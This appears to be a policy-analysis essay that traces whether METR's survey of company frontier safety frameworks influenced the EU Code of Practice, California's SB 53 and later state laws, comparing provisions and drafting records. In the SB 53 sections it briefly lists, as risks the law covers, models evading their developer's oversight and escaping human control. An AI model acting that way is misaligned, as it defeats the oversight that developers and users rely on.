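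Some of the Code's exemptions depend on other models. Signatories needn't protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. They can also skip some work if a model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". This second exemption resembles G42's shortcut of relying on another company's evaluation, but the Code's conditions are tighter. The signatory must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

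Common practice still has a formal place in the Code. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. The Code usually requires at least the "state of the art", which is a higher standard, for instance in model evaluations and in the framework itself, so signatories will often have to go beyond best practice. METR's counts of which elements appear in company policies can't establish what best practice is, because they show which subjects companies address rather than which methods companies accept as best.

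### Citations, drafters and contracts

The final safety chapter doesn't name METR, the Seoul commitments or any company's policy. It does name RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of guidance that a company might follow. Because the drafters named outside research at least once, their omission of METR is slightly stronger evidence that they didn't draw on its survey. But the chapter mentions few sources besides laws, so they may have read the survey without naming it.

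The chairs described their sources more generally in the drafts. In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they listed the literature on AI governance, international approaches, "industry best practice" and the expertise of providers and working group members. The second draft has nearly the same list. The literature could include METR's survey, but the mention of industry practice is better evidence that the chairs drew on the company policies directly.

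The second draft contains two further signs that the drafters had those policies in mind. First, signatories were to keep their frameworks up to date by taking into account "other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". METR's survey would have been a convenient way to do this, since it had already collected the main ones, though the draft's provision on updating doesn't mention it. Second, the drafters suggested "if-then" requirements, the idea that METR had proposed in 2023 and that the first three companies had adopted.

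At least one drafter had studied company frameworks independently. In September 2024 Markus Anderljung, who became a vice-chair of the governance group, published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* with Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. He would not have needed METR's survey to learn what the frameworks contained, though he may well have read it. No chair or vice-chair is known to have credited the survey.

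The European Commission says the first draft of the code was based on the public consultation and the workshop with providers, so companies could contribute more directly than through METR's survey. The consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew another 354 and 336. METR may have sent one of these, but the totals don't identify the contributors.

METR has a contract with the European AI Office, to which it says it gives technical assistance, and the survey could have reached the Code's drafters that way. But no known start date or description of the work connects it to the drafting. The Office selected the chairs and gave them legal advice and organisational support but didn't write the Code, so even early advice from METR would have had to be passed on to the drafters to affect the text.

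The survey came out early enough to influence the Code, but most of the similarities between them could also have come from other sources, and there is no record of the survey reaching the drafters. The evidence that the Code drew on company policies is considerably stronger. The policies predate the Code and match it in some details, and the drafters said they drew on industry practice. It is unclear which policy, if any, supplied a particular provision.

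### Other sources for the same rules

Article 55 of the AI Act explains part of the match by itself. It requires companies to:

- evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack.

The drafters had to cover these subjects regardless of what METR published. Weight security follows from the last duty, and safeguards after release from the second. METR's survey has no element for incident reporting, but the Code normally gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights.

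The Seoul commitments, which predate the survey by three months, cover capability thresholds, company frameworks and a halt to development, none of which Article 55 mentions. Article 56 also required the drafters to take international approaches into account. However, there is little more documentary evidence that the code drew on the Seoul commitments than that it drew on METR's survey. In the second draft, the drafters named four international texts as examples of those they had used in choosing risks. These included the G7's code of conduct and the interim version of an international scientific report that Bengio chaired, but not the Seoul commitments. The commitments are still more likely than the survey to have influenced the code, because governments and most of the leading companies had publicly agreed to them.

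The best-documented influence on the Code is ordinary risk management. The drafters wrote in December 2024 that their "primary goal" for the sections on identifying, analysing and evaluating risks was to align them with existing risk-management standards. The final Code follows the same sequence. A company identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces them if they aren't. METR instead organises its survey around the parts of a company policy.

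The Code differs most clearly from frontier safety policies in its rules on accountability. It separates four jobs: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how the company manages it, and checking that the arrangement is adequate. A company can meet the requirement by, among other things, giving the monitoring job to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. Banks and other industries have long used similar divisions, but few frontier safety policies had adopted them.

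The Code would probably have covered all nine elements without the survey. METR's 2023 proposal may have contributed, through the first company policies, to the Code's basic structure of tiers linked to safeguards. Any such influence would have occurred even if METR had never compared the policies.

### Influence in the other direction

There is much better evidence that the Code influenced METR and the companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated on 13 August 2025, draws "primarily" on the Code's safety chapter and "secondarily" on the survey, according to its opening note. An April version drew in the same way on the Code's third draft. METR placed both versions in the public domain so that any developer could adapt them.

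In the example, the Code supplies the structure, including the four risks, the measurable tiers and the forecasts, and company practice helps fill in the details. For biological and chemical weapons, METR describes a tier for models that would significantly improve a non-expert's chances of causing mass casualties. To make the tier measurable, METR cites Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already taken precautions because the models might have reached similar thresholds. A new model that performs about as well on the relevant tests would presumably reach the tier too.

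METR's tiers also became easier to measure between the two versions. In April, METR described a dangerous cyber model as one that could carry out attacks with the sophistication and scale typical of a state. By August, it defined the tier as a model that could solve hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. For manipulation, METR tells the developer in an opening note to define a measurable tier, which suggests that company policies offered little to copy. METR also warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient and that the Code doesn't prescribe METR's tiers.

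Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy closely follows the Code's wording. The Code requires a signatory to reassess its framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be "materially undermined". Google DeepMind uses both phrases for the same purpose. Like the Code, it divides its review into whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. It also adopted the Code's terms "harmful manipulation" and "post-market monitoring". These similarities are far more specific than anything linking the Code to METR's survey.

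The Code is a likely reason why OpenAI's 2026 document on legal requirements covers manipulation, a danger that OpenAI had stopped tracking in its main framework.

In December 2025, METR cited passages that closely follow the Code to support Google DeepMind's marks for evaluation frequency and for updating. Google DeepMind already had both marks in March, so the totals didn't change, but the newer passages aren't independent evidence of what companies would do without regulation. Only the policies that companies published before the Code can show what practice its drafters could draw on.

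## Did US laws draw on the survey?

Company policies influenced US law more clearly than they influenced the EU code. The opening findings of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mention the companies' frameworks but not METR's survey. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and several companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House on some of the same subjects.

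### How SB 53 makes a company's promises binding

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, requires each "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. These developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's figure) and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers covered by state and EU rules.

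The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, such as capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights. The Legislature left the content to the companies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's floor vote, explains that developers only have to state "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its published framework.

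SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but also a reason to make those promises vague. Suppose a company writes that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. If it then releases a model without the test, it has broken its framework and could be fined. If it had promised to test only "where appropriate", it probably wouldn't have broken its framework.

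A company can also weaken a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without such a law, AI companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and eight weeks later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. There is no sign that this broke the law or that the law caused it, but it shows that the requirement to justify a change publicly is fairly easy to meet.

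A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that meets the definition, and pausing training for several months would cost far more. The threat of a fine is therefore more likely to make companies publish reports on time than to make them stop training a valuable model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for their legal duties, so a promise that appears only in the main safety policy might not count as part of the framework. SB 53 still applies to the main policy, however, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

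### SB 53 beside METR's nine elements

In the December 2025 edition, METR quoted passages from SB 53 under seven of the nine elements. The table lists these passages with the number of policies in which METR found each element.

| METR's element | Policies | What SB 53 requires of a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | describe how it defines and assesses them |
| Model weight security | 11 | describe how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders |
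| Deployment mitigations | 12 | describe how it applies mitigations in light of its risk assessments |
| Halting deployment | 9 | describe how it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy |
| Halting development | 8 | no passage |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | no passage |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model; send the state summaries on internal use, normally every three months |
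| Accountability | 12 | describe its use of outside assessors and its internal governance; protect whistleblowers |
| Updating the policy | 12 | review the framework yearly and justify material changes |

The two elements without a passage, elicitation and halting development, are also the two that METR found in the fewest policies. There are 36 ways to choose two elements out of nine, so a random pair would match these two only about 3% of the time. Lawmakers seem to have kept to subjects that most companies already covered.

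That doesn't mean lawmakers consulted METR's counts. The cost of stopping development could explain both the low count and why the law doesn't require it, since lawmakers can expect strong opposition to such a requirement. The explanation for elicitation is simpler: it concerns how well a company runs its tests, and the Legislature chose not to set standards for that.

Seven matches is also a generous count. The passage matched to halting deployment doesn't require a company to halt anything. A company could review an alarming assessment and still release the model if its framework allowed it. The passages matched to evaluation frequency set dates for publishing and reporting results, but not for testing. On a strict reading, SB 53 matches five elements, and the link with METR's counts is weaker, because halting deployment and evaluation frequency each appear in nine policies, the same number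 as capability thresholds, which the law clearly covers.

Three of the law's ten topics have no heading in METR's survey: the use of outside standards and best practices, the response to safety incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that it evades the company's oversight. If the drafters used METR's list, they added some topics and left out others.

The dangers SB 53 covers also differ from those in most company policies. The law covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. Each counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Automated AI research, one of the three threats METR found most often, isn't on the list.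 Most company policies also cover models that help human hackers. The bill did too in July 2025, but the final text doesn't.

SB 53 is clearer than some of the policies about whether competitors' models count as existing sources of dangerous information. Amazon's baseline of public tools might include a rival's chatbot. SB 53 excludes risks from information only if people can already find it in much the same form outside a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose AI model), so a company can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

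### The clause on best practices

The first of the ten topics is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This clause is the most direct way for common practice to acquire legal weight, but it only requires the company to describe its approach to these practices, not to adopt them. The law also doesn't define an industry consensus or specify who decides that one exists.

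METR's counts of how many policies include each element could serve as evidence of only a limited consensus. A lawyer could reasonably use them to argue that developers agree on the need to protect model weights, but not on how much protection is enough, which a court or regulator would need to know. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief would probably be better evidence, because it is at least presented as a preliminary consensus among the Forum's members.

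A practice could become binding on a company that named it in its framework. For example, if a company wrote that it follows a particular security standard, ignoring that standard would violate the framework. The legal force would come from the company's own promise, regardless of how many other companies had made the same one.

SB 53 mentions industry best practice again in its rules on the reports that accompany new models. It encourages companies to match or exceed that practice but explicitly doesn't require them to.

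### Where the provisions came from

The survey appeared early enough to influence SB 53. METR published the edition with the presence table on 26 March 2025. At that time the bill dealt only with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April. By July the bill included a duty to publish a safety protocol.

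However, the idea of a compulsory protocol predates METR's survey. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed one in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. METR's first edition came out only weeks before the veto, too late to have suggested the idea.

The July version of SB 53 also lacked capability thresholds, which are the first element on METR's list and central to most company policies. Drafters working from the survey would probably have included them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposes adding thresholds and cites as its source a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June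 2025.

Officials credit that report more often than any other source. Wiener said the bill drew on its recommendations, and Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that his office changed the bill to "more closely align" with them. The committee quotes the experts' argument that people need to know about a model's risks, the measures against them and how the two relate. It also quotes their comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer.

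Officials and companies also said openly that the bill built on company practice:

- In finding (l) of the law, the Legislature describes the creation, use and publication of frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. It adds that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail.
- Senator Wiener's office wrote that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".
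- Anthropic told the Legislature that the bill would "formalize practices" it and many others already followed. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches.

These three statements are much better evidence than a resemblance between two lists, because people involved in the bill describe the connection themselves. The evidence is strongest for the general idea of publishing a framework and following it. None of the statements links a specific provision to a specific policy, and the Legislature's complaint about inconsistent reporting suggests that legislators wanted to improve company practice as well as preserve it.

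The Seoul commitments probably contributed too. Wiener's office didn't name them in that passage, but its description fits them, and all four companies had signed them. SB 53 also uses the phrase "unreleased model weights", which appears in the Seoul text, but this is weak evidence at best because METR's first edition quoted the same commitment.

None of these explanations mentions METR's survey. The survey could still have reached the bill through the expert report or through the bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. There was considerable overlap among the people who worked on the California and EU rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair for the EU code's transparency chapter. Many of the same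 companies and civil society groups gave their views in both places.

CSIS calls this process "coevolution" and thinks it explains the similarities better than the idea that the EU exported its rules. That seems right, but coevolution makes it very hard to isolate the influence of any single document. A drafter could have read METR's survey, three company policies and a draft of the EU code in the same month. By the tests used for the EU code, the survey came out early enough to have influenced the law, but the two match only loosely, and there is no documented route by which the survey reached the law.

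### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same companies and risks as SB 53, according to the July 2026 update of METR's guide, but requires more detailed frameworks. Companies must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

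The act was stricter before its final amendments. CSIS reports that an earlier version would have barred companies from deploying high-risk models and required them to get outside evaluations. The signed law contains neither rule, and developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on frameworks and audits apply from 1 January 2028. Every large developer must then hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework, followed it and released the required reports, but doesn't judge whether its models are safe. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

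(METR and CSIS disagree about how quickly companies must report incidents in Illinois. METR gives 72 hours and cites the relevant section of the act, while CSIS gives 15 days. METR's guide is the more recent of the two and is probably right.)

The audit that Illinois requires by law resembles Anthropic's yearly compliance review, the only one of its kind in METR's survey. Illinois didn't necessarily copy Anthropic, because the California committee had proposed yearly audits in July 2025. Those would have started in 2030, but the state's Legislature dropped them before the final vote.

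Otherwise, the two laws add little evidence about whether lawmakers drew on METR's survey, because both are so close to SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" and that other states moved towards it once it had become an accepted benchmark. If so, the similar wording in three states may reflect one set of choices made by California's lawmakers.

### Why the milder bills passed

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four duties appeared in all of them: to have a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to reduce them. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

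SB 1047 is the main example of a bill that went too far. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. None of this is in SB 53, which became milder still in its last weeks. Among other changes, the September amendments:

- removed the independent audits;
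- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- made companies' assessments of internal use confidential.

The pattern is real, but it rests on only a few bills and can't show that lawmakers started from company practice. They may have started with stricter requirements and removed those that companies opposed most. The result would look much like existing practice, since companies have the least reason to oppose what they already do. The history of SB 53 after July fits this explanation well. The Illinois audit requirement shows that a law can pass with at least one duty that most companies hadn't accepted voluntarily.

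Although SB 53 was close to company practice, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed it in September unless the Legislature amended it further. They objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. They also thought the revenue threshold was misguided because small developers can build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with capable models.

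Other critics think the law requires too little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers the approach of the RAISE Act as it stood in November 2025, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, based on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments.

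This would give company practice far more legal force than SB 53 does. An agency could start from a list like METR's, decide how strong each safeguard must be, and make the result compulsory. But it might mistake common practice for good practice. SaferAI gave the best of the twelve policies only 34%, so a standard based on what most companies promise would be weak. A standard based on the strongest example of each provision would be much stricter.

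The question matters outside California because SB 53 may already work as a national standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that most major AI companies operate in the state and are unlikely to follow different safety practices elsewhere. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that CSIS describes as built on the same core duties. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, duties that states adopted partly because companies could accept them would become the national rule, and states couldn't add to them during that time.

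### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported the first deadlines in December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

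The companies' promise to form safety teams by December requires little change, because nearly every policy in METR's survey already made some internal team or official responsible for risk. Hiring outside auditors, also due in December, is a bigger step and comes a year before Illinois requires audits. The auditors' value will depend on what they are allowed to examine. An auditor who only confirms that a safety team exists would add much less than one who checks whether the company followed its framework.

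It is too early to tell whether the minimum standards will draw on the controls that companies already have in common. The accord is voluntary, but California could enforce parts of it indirectly. If a company covered by SB 53 wrote the audits or the new controls into its framework, it could be fined for failing to carry them out.
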